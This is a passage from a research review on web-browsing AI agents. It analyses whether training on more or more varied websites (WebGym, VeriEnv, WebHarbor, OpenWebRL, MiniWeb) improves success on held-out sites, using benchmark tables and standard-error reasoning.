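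The pattern is encouraging, but the fine-tuned models were a weak baseline on WebArena. They solved between 5.5% and 7.3% of WebArena-Lite, or 9 to 12 of its 165 tasks, while the models that Qi and colleagues and Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on demonstrations solved 20% or more. Even the agents that trained on simulated WebArena tasks solved only 9.1% to 14.5%. (The paper's text gives a figure above 30%, which must refer to a relative improvement.) The comparison on WebShop was more demanding, since the fine-tuned models solved 32.0% to 35.1% there. But comparing an agent with fine-tuned models doesn't show how much it improved on its own untrained state. The simulated pages may also have made transfer easier, because they present both sites as similar lists of elements.

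In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on ALFWorld by reinforcement learning solved 5.7% of WebShop tasks. A second version, which also learned to predict the results of its actions, solved 10.8%. Its average score, which includes partial credit, was 44.8, compared with 13.2 for the first version. Learning how an environment responds therefore seems to transfer better than learning only which actions earn rewards. However, there is no score for the untrained model, so it is unclear whether training improved either version's performance on WebShop or the second version's performance just fell by less.

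### How far the results apply to websites

Liu and colleagues distinguish in-domain generalisation, such as moving from shopping on Amazon to shopping on eBay, from generalisation to settings where the tools, observations and goals all change. Their experiments test the second kind. By their definition, much of what a web agent faces on a new site is in-domain. Poor transfer from a grid world to a shop therefore does not show that transfer from one shop to another, or even from a shop to a forum, would be poor.

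Environments differ most visibly in their actions. WebShop has searching and clicking, ALFWorld has more than a dozen commands, including heating, cooling and slicing, and BabyAI has turning and moving forward. WebArena sites share the same actions and page format, and they use menus, forms and search boxes in broadly similar ways. For the 7-billion-parameter model of Xi and colleagues, training on easy WebShop tasks produced 94% of the available gain on hard ones, while training on SearchQA, the best of the other environments, produced 32% of the available gain on WebShop. A new website will usually resemble the training sites more than SearchQA resembles WebShop, but less than hard WebShop tasks resemble easy ones, so a result between those two figures would be unsurprising. The gains that some agents made on websites left out of their training are consistent with that.

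The findings that concern training more than distance are more likely to apply to web agents. Reinforcement learning in a single environment can reduce abilities the model already had, as it did in all 12 comparisons that began from a warmed-up model. Web agents normally start reinforcement learning from such a model, so an experimenter who tests only the untrained and final versions could miss a loss. For example, if imitation raised success on a held-out website from 10% to 25% and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 20%, those two tests would show only a 10-point gain.

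## Experiments that vary the number and breadth of training sites

If web agents overfit because they practise on too few sites, training them on more sites should raise their success on held-out sites. However, few experiments vary only the number of training sites. Adding sites usually also adds more tasks, more attempts and other kinds of work, any of which could raise the score.

### WebGym

Bai and colleagues describe WebGym as the largest open training environment for web agents that work from screenshots. Its training set has 292,092 tasks on 127,645 live websites. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct to imitate its own successful attempts, as PAE does. The model's success rate rose from 26.2% to 42.9% on their test set of 1,167 held-out websites with one task each.

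This gain is more than eight times its standard error. Memorised routes cannot explain it, because no test site appeared in training. An unfamiliar prompt probably doesn't explain it either, since the untrained model scored only 27.4% with the prompt its developers recommend.

However, the agent practised on fewer than 127,645 sites. In one of the comparisons described below, it made only about 36,000 attempts. About half of the tasks also come from just 20 sites, and the other sites have little more than one task each. An agent that drew 36,000 of these tasks at random would make about 900 attempts on each of the 20 common sites and would visit most of the others at most once.

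Bai and colleagues chose this mixture so that the common sites would provide repetition and the rare ones variety. An agent that memorised routes through the 20 common sites would still have to navigate an unfamiliar site in the other half of its attempts. The overall result doesn't show how much each half contributed.

### Removing half of the subject areas

To measure the value of breadth, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the tasks into 24 subject areas and then removed half of them at random. This left 53% of the tasks, or about 150,000. They compared the resulting agent with one trained in the same way on all areas. The table shows both agents, followed by three later versions of the training.

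| Training | Best test score | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the subject areas, mostly medium and hard tasks | 31.0% | |
| All areas, mostly medium and hard tasks | 34.5% | +3.5 |
| All areas, easy tasks only | 36.9% | +2.4 |
| All areas, tasks drawn at random | 38.2% | +1.3 |
| The same, with shorter attempts | 42.9% | +4.7 |

Removing the areas reduced both the variety and the number of tasks. Bai and colleagues attribute the effect to the lost variety, because the agent made only 36,000 attempts and still had about 150,000 tasks to draw from. Most attempts were therefore at new tasks, so the agent had little chance to overfit by repeating tasks.

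This argument is mostly sound, but it is weaker for the hard tasks. The task proportions imply that only about 9,400 of the 292,092 tasks were hard, but 30% of attempts were at hard tasks. The agent would therefore have attempted each hard task about 1.1 times on average with the full set and 2.2 times with half of the areas removed. Bai and colleagues suspect that repeating hard tasks caused overfitting in the full run, where the test score began to fall after 36,000 to 42,000 attempts. Repetition could therefore explain part of the 3.5-point difference. The difference is also only about 1.8 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent.

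Even if lost variety is the cause, it could have hurt performance in two ways. An agent that never trained on travel sites may do worse on new travel sites because it has never used a calendar to choose a flight. Or it may do worse on every kind of new site because it learned weaker general habits from narrower training. Separate test scores for the removed and retained areas would distinguish these explanations, but Bai and colleagues break their results down only by difficulty.

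The agent trained on half of the areas still scored 4.8 points above the untrained model. Bai and colleagues achieved the largest gain in the table without adding sites, by reducing the maximum length of an attempt from 15, 30 and 45 steps for easy, medium and hard tasks to 10, 20 and 30. They suggest that long attempts often succeed only after a lot of unproductive exploration, which the agent then learns to imitate. The phone-app experiments with different weightings pointed to a similar problem.

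### VeriEnv's recreated websites

*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* takes a cheaper route to a large number of sandboxes. Its system, VeriEnv, builds them and trains on them as follows:

1. A coding agent running GPT-5.2 looks at screenshots of a real site and writes a working copy, including a database.
2. It opens the copy in a browser, looks for faults and fixes them.
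3. A language model writes about 50 tasks for the site, each with a program that checks the answer against the database.
4. The model in training attempts the tasks, and supervised fine-tuning teaches it to imitate the attempts that passed.

Recreating each site took an average of 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60. The team left out sites that overlap with its test sets and trained two small models on 97 recreated sites. It tested them on WebArena-Lite and on 220 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites.

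| Model | WebArena-Lite, before → after | Online-Mind2Web, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.9% → 13.9% | 13.2% → 20.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0% → 12.7% | 11.4% → 24.5% |

Both models improved on both tests without training on the test sites. The smallest gain, Qwen's on WebArena-Lite, was ten tasks, or about 1.8 standard errors. The other three gains were at least two standard errors. The models started from such low scores that better formatting may explain much of the improvement, and they still failed more than 85% of the WebArena-Lite tasks.

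The team compared VeriEnv with fine-tuning on Agent Data Protocol, a collection that merges many existing datasets for training agents. This fine-tuning raised the Llama model's score on Online-Mind2Web to 24.1%, nearly as high as VeriEnv did, possibly because some of the data came from related tasks. But it lowered the Qwen model's scores on both tests. The paper attributes this drop to the mixture of datasets, which made Qwen's reasoning less coherent and its actions less likely to follow the required format.

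VeriEnv is also one of the few papers to test the effect of the number of sites directly. Scores on both benchmarks generally rose as agents trained on larger shares of its environments. But each additional site added about 50 tasks, so agents trained on more sites probably also learned from more successful attempts. The trend is consistent with variety helping, but more data from the original sites might have produced some of the improvement.

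### Training on a single recreated site

The same team also tried the opposite approach, making copies of WebArena sites and training an agent repeatedly on one copy at a time. Scores on three sites rose over successive rounds of training, especially on the content-management system and the shop. They rose more than with PAE's method, which relies on a language model to judge attempts.

The experiment shows that repeated practice helps an agent master one site. The paper reports no tests of these single-site agents on other sites, so the experiment doesn't show whether that practice makes them perform worse elsewhere. An easy follow-up would be to test the agent trained on the copied shop on WebArena's forum and GitLab, and compare its score there with those of the untrained model and an agent that made the same number of attempts across 97 sites.

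### The quality of generated sites

Generated sites are useful only if they work and their rewards are correct. Four graduate students who checked a sample of VeriEnv's sites and tasks found that 90% of the tasks were possible but only 76% of the checking programs judged success correctly. The most common fault came from resets that filled the database with different random data, so the stored answer no longer matched the site. Adding more sites with this fault would give the agent more variety but also more wrong rewards.

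The number of training sites does not measure their difficulty, realism or interactivity. GUI-Genesis rebuilds real apps as executable environments, ranging in number from 240 to 969. But some of its lists of choices are so short that an agent can often succeed without reading them carefully, however many apps it trains on. Weblica combines cached copies of real websites with synthesised sites. A cached copy preserves a real site's appearance but offers only the saved pages, while a synthesised site can let the agent place an order and see the result.

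In *WebHarbor*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) relied more heavily on people. Coding agents built 153 replicas of real websites, and volunteers compared them with the originals and tried the tasks. Most sites went through two or three rounds of review. In a pilot of 26 sites, 13 had visual defects, such as pictures that did not match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow functions.

The instructions for the coding agents also include rules to prevent shortcuts. For each task, the replica must offer at least five plausible items that each fail exactly one requirement, such as a jacket in the right size and colour that costs too much. If a task calls for opening a product's page, the answer must not be visible in the list of search results. These rules address a problem that removing unrelated records may have caused in the phone-app experiments.

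### 704 live sites against 123 replicas

*WebHarbor* also includes the closest comparison of two sets of training sites. It started with a model from *OpenWebRL*. *OpenWebRL* first fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking on 412 successful trajectories that a much larger model had produced on 70 live websites, then continued with online reinforcement learning on about 2,200 tasks from WebGym.

An agent that first imitated 1,900 less carefully selected demonstrations began well but soon stopped improving, and it finished below the agent that had imitated only 412. The team suspects that heavier imitation left the model less able to change during reinforcement learning.

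The WebHarbor team trained the same 412-trajectory model with the same algorithm, browser tools and type of reward, but on its own website replicas. By the team's count, OpenWebRL's agent had practised on 2,102 tasks from 704 live sites. The new agent practised on a similar number of tasks, 2,288, from less than a fifth as many sites, 123 replicas. The table gives success rates at each stage.

| Test | Untrained | After imitation | After 704 live sites | After 123 replicas |
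|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, live sites | 52.6% | 60.2% | 74.1% | 81.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web, live sites | 32.0% | 47.0% | 67.0% | 70.4% |
| WebArena, 226 tasks | 17.3% | 26.1% | 20.4% | 28.8% |
| The same, without automatic login | 15.5% | 21.2% | 16.8% | 26.1% |
| WebHarbor's test set, 306 tasks | 19.7% | 29.1% | 19.7% | 30.0% |

Both agents improved greatly on live sites, but their scores are not strictly comparable. The replica-trained agent's scores exclude attempts that a website blocked. The other agent's scores come from *OpenWebRL*, which counted every task and used a paid browser service to reduce blocking. In the WebHarbor team's experiments, bot detection blocked about 38% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks, so the difference in method could easily account for a 3.4-point lead.

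Online-Mind2Web also doesn't cleanly test either agent on unseen sites. All 123 training replicas are copies of websites in that benchmark. *OpenWebRL* removed training tasks that overlapped with its benchmarks but does not mention removing the benchmarks' websites. WebVoyager is a better test of the replica-trained agent because WebHarbor excluded all 15 WebVoyager sites from training.

### A fall after reinforcement learning

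On WebArena, reinforcement learning on live sites seems to have made the agent worse. Its score fell from 26.1% to 20.4%, a loss of 13 tasks out of 226. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.261\times 0.739}{226}+\frac{0.204\times 0.796}{226}} \approx 0.040.$$

The fall of 5.7 points is therefore about 1.4 standard errors, so chance could explain it. A similar fall without automatic login adds little evidence because the tasks are the same. The fall of 9.4 points on WebHarbor's test set is more convincing, because it is about 2.7 standard errors. It left the agent with exactly the score the model had before imitation.

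Training on 704 sites produced large gains on live websites and probably a loss on self-hosted ones. Comparing only the untrained and final models would have missed this, because their scores on WebHarbor's test set are identical.

The agent trained on replicas avoided the loss but hardly improved on self-hosted sites. Reinforcement learning added 2.7 points on WebArena, or six tasks, which could easily be chance. On WebHarbor's own test set it added just 0.9 points. The gain was 6.0 points when an agent acted as judge, but that is still only about 1.5 standard errors.

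On both tests, the statistically significant differences that *WebHarbor* reports are between the two agents trained by reinforcement learning. Most of the replica-trained agent's lead comes from the other agent's decline.

The small gain on WebHarbor's test set is surprising because most of that set comes from the training sites. The test set has at most two tasks per site, so its 306 tasks must include two from each of the 153 sites. Of these, 246 come from sites the agent trained on and 60 from held-out sites. The agent's measured gains were much larger on live sites, whereas an agent that had mainly memorised its training sites should have improved most on this test.

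### The kinds of task an agent practises

The WebHarbor team attributes the result to its tasks covering work that live-web training mostly leaves out. An agent on a live site usually looks for public information, because researchers don't want it to place real orders or change real accounts. None of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks requires a login. In WebHarbor, 31.8% of the tasks require one and 35.6% make a lasting change, such as booking a room or saving a video.

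The results by kind of task partly support this explanation. The replica-trained agent's lead over the live-trained one was largest on tasks that involve logging in on WebHarbor's test set (13.3 points) and on transactions on WebArena (21.4 points). But the replica-trained agent also led on every other kind of task in both tests, so practice with accounts and transactions is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

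The results for individual WebArena sites do not fit it well either. These are the numbers of tasks solved with automatic login, calculated from the percentages.

| Site | Tasks | After imitation | After 704 live sites | After 123 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 55 | 20 | 16 | 18 |
| Content management | 57 | 14 | 12 | 19 |
| Forum | 26 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| GitLab | 56 | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| Map | 32 | 6 | 3 | 7 |

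The live-trained agent did no worse on GitLab but solved only half as many map tasks, which mostly involve finding information. If it had lost its ability to change things on a site, its performance should have dropped most on GitLab and the content-management system. The results therefore give little support to that explanation, though the numbers are too small to rule it out.

Other differences between live sites and replicas could have caused the decline. During live training, the agent's average attempt on Online-Mind2Web fell from 14.0 steps to 8.9. Stopping sooner is efficient when the task is to find a fact, but it could be a mistake when the agent still has to save a form. The agent also spent more of its steps working out what was blocking it, which is useful on the live web but may waste effort in a sandbox.

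Local web addresses may also help explain the fall from six forum tasks to two. Hwang and colleagues found that some models tried to leave WebArena's forum for the real Reddit when they saw a local address. An agent that has practised only on live sites may be more likely to do this than one that has practised on local replicas. The agents' recorded addresses would show whether they tried to reach Reddit.

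Stricter verifiers are a less likely cause. After reinforcement learning on live sites, the agent's score on WebHarbor's test set fell by 9.8 points under the agent judge (from 35.5% to 25.7%) and by 9.4 points under the verifier.

Training a third agent only on WebHarbor's information-seeking tasks could test the task-type explanation. If its WebArena score also fell, the likely cause would be the lack of practice with accounts and transactions. If the score didn't fall, the cause would more likely be something about live sites.

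### MiniWeb's short exercises

The choice of training tasks also matters when the sites stay the same. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) built MiniWeb, a collection of 65 imitation websites, and used 52 of them for training. They identified 37 basic interactions, such as setting a slider or filtering a list, and generated 3,128 successful demonstrations, most covering a single interaction. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on these demonstrations using supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

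Training raised success from 55.3% to 80.3% on 103 short, single-interaction tasks from the 13 held-out sites. But on ordinary tasks, which combine several interactions, the trained agent did no better on MiniWeb's held-out sites and worse on other benchmarks.

| System | MiniWeb's held-out sites | WebArena-Lite | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, untrained | 38.7% | 27.1% | 45.5% | 17.9% |
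| Single agent, trained on short exercises | 39.2% | 20.3% | 32.8% | 8.6% |
| Planner with untrained executor | 45.2% | 30.7% | 59.9% | 21.8% |
| Planner with executor trained on whole tasks | 47.8% | 34.2% | 62.1% | 23.2% |
| Planner with executor trained on short exercises | 58.1% | 36.4% | 65.5% | 33.9% |

The fall from 27.1% to 20.3% on WebArena-Lite is about 1.6 standard errors by the paper's estimates, and the fall on WebVoyager is more than four. Pham-Dinh and colleagues explain that the agent often stopped after one interaction, as most of its demonstrations had. Removing this stop was not enough to solve the problem. The demonstrations also specified which interaction to perform, whereas an ordinary task describes only the final goal.

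To get around this, Pham-Dinh and colleagues added a planner. The untrained model breaks each task into short instructions, and the trained model, called the executor, carries them out one at a time. With the planner, the same training that had hurt the single agent raised scores on all four tests.

The agent had therefore learned skills that worked on unfamiliar websites, but it could use them only when the instructions resembled those in training. It had overfitted to a family of environments, the broadest of the levels described at the start, even with 52 training sites. Adding sites with the same kind of exercise might not have prevented this, though Pham-Dinh and colleagues did not vary the number of sites to test it.

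They compared training on the short exercises with training on an equal number of whole-task demonstrations from the same sites. With a planner, the executor trained on short exercises did better on all four tests. It led by 10.7 points on Online-Mind2Web (p < 0.001) but by only 2.2 points on WebArena-Lite, which could be chance. Its lead of about 10 points on MiniWeb's held-out sites is uncertain after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.081).

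Using a planner may have given training on the short exercises an advantage, because the planner gives the executor the same kind of short instructions as those exercises. A fairer comparison would also include a single agent trained on whole tasks.

### Separating the number of sites from the amount of practice

The experiments differ so much in the number of tasks per site that their results can't be placed on a single curve.

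| Training set | Sites | Tasks | Average tasks per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, as used by Wei and colleagues | 5 | 647 | 129 |
| VeriEnv | 97 | about 4,800 | about 50 |
| WebHarbor | 123 | 2,288 | 19 |
| OpenWebRL | 704 | 2,102 | 3 |
| WebGym | 127,645 | 292,092 | 2 |

If a training run covers N sites with m tasks each and the agent makes k attempts at every task, the total number of attempts is

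$$A = N \times m \times k.$$

OpenWebRL's agent made about 54,000 attempts in its main run, or roughly 25 per task. This averages about 77 attempts for each of the 704 sites, which is enough for some repetition.

To isolate the effect of the number of training sites, an experimenter should keep the total number of tasks and the attempts per task the same. For example, 2,400 tasks with 20 attempts each could come from 5 sites with 480 tasks each, 50 sites with 48, or 400 sites with 6. The sites should all be replicas or all be live, and the mix of information-seeking and state-changing tasks should be the same for every number of sites.

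To separate the effects of variety and number, researchers would need another comparison, such as training one agent on 50 shops and another on 50 sites of ten kinds. If both did equally well on new shops but the second did better on new forums, variety would matter more than number. If the first did much better on new shops, concentrated practice on one kind of site would have an advantage.

A test set like that of Bai and colleagues would be large enough for such an experiment. With 1,167 tasks and success rates near 40%, the difference between two agents has a standard error of about 2 points, so the test would usually detect a difference of 6 points. Each condition would also need several training runs. The WebHarbor team compared only two agents, so a different random seed might have changed either agent's result.

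### Frontier models on replica sites

The models trained in these experiments have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and much stronger models already solve most of the tasks on such replicas. On WebHarbor's test set, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 86.7% by the verifier and 95.4% by the agent judge. The paper's text reports more than 95% on both measures, but its table does not support that. WebHarbor's own 4-billion-parameter agent scored 30.0% by the verifier and 41.5% by the agent judge.

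The software around a frontier model can affect its score more than any difference in training sites measured here. GPT-5.5's verifier score was 26.9% with the same browser software as the small agents and 79.7% with OpenCode, an open-source coding agent to which the team had added browser tools. GPT-6 Astra scored about the same with both.

GPT-6 Astra's high score on WebHarbor cannot show whether training on a broader set of sites prevents overfitting, because the developers of frontier models do not disclose which websites their models trained on. The model may have trained on thousands of sites, on replicas much like WebHarbor's, or on very few websites. WebHarbor's replicas also copy well-known sites such as Airbnb and YouTube, which a large model will have encountered in pretraining.
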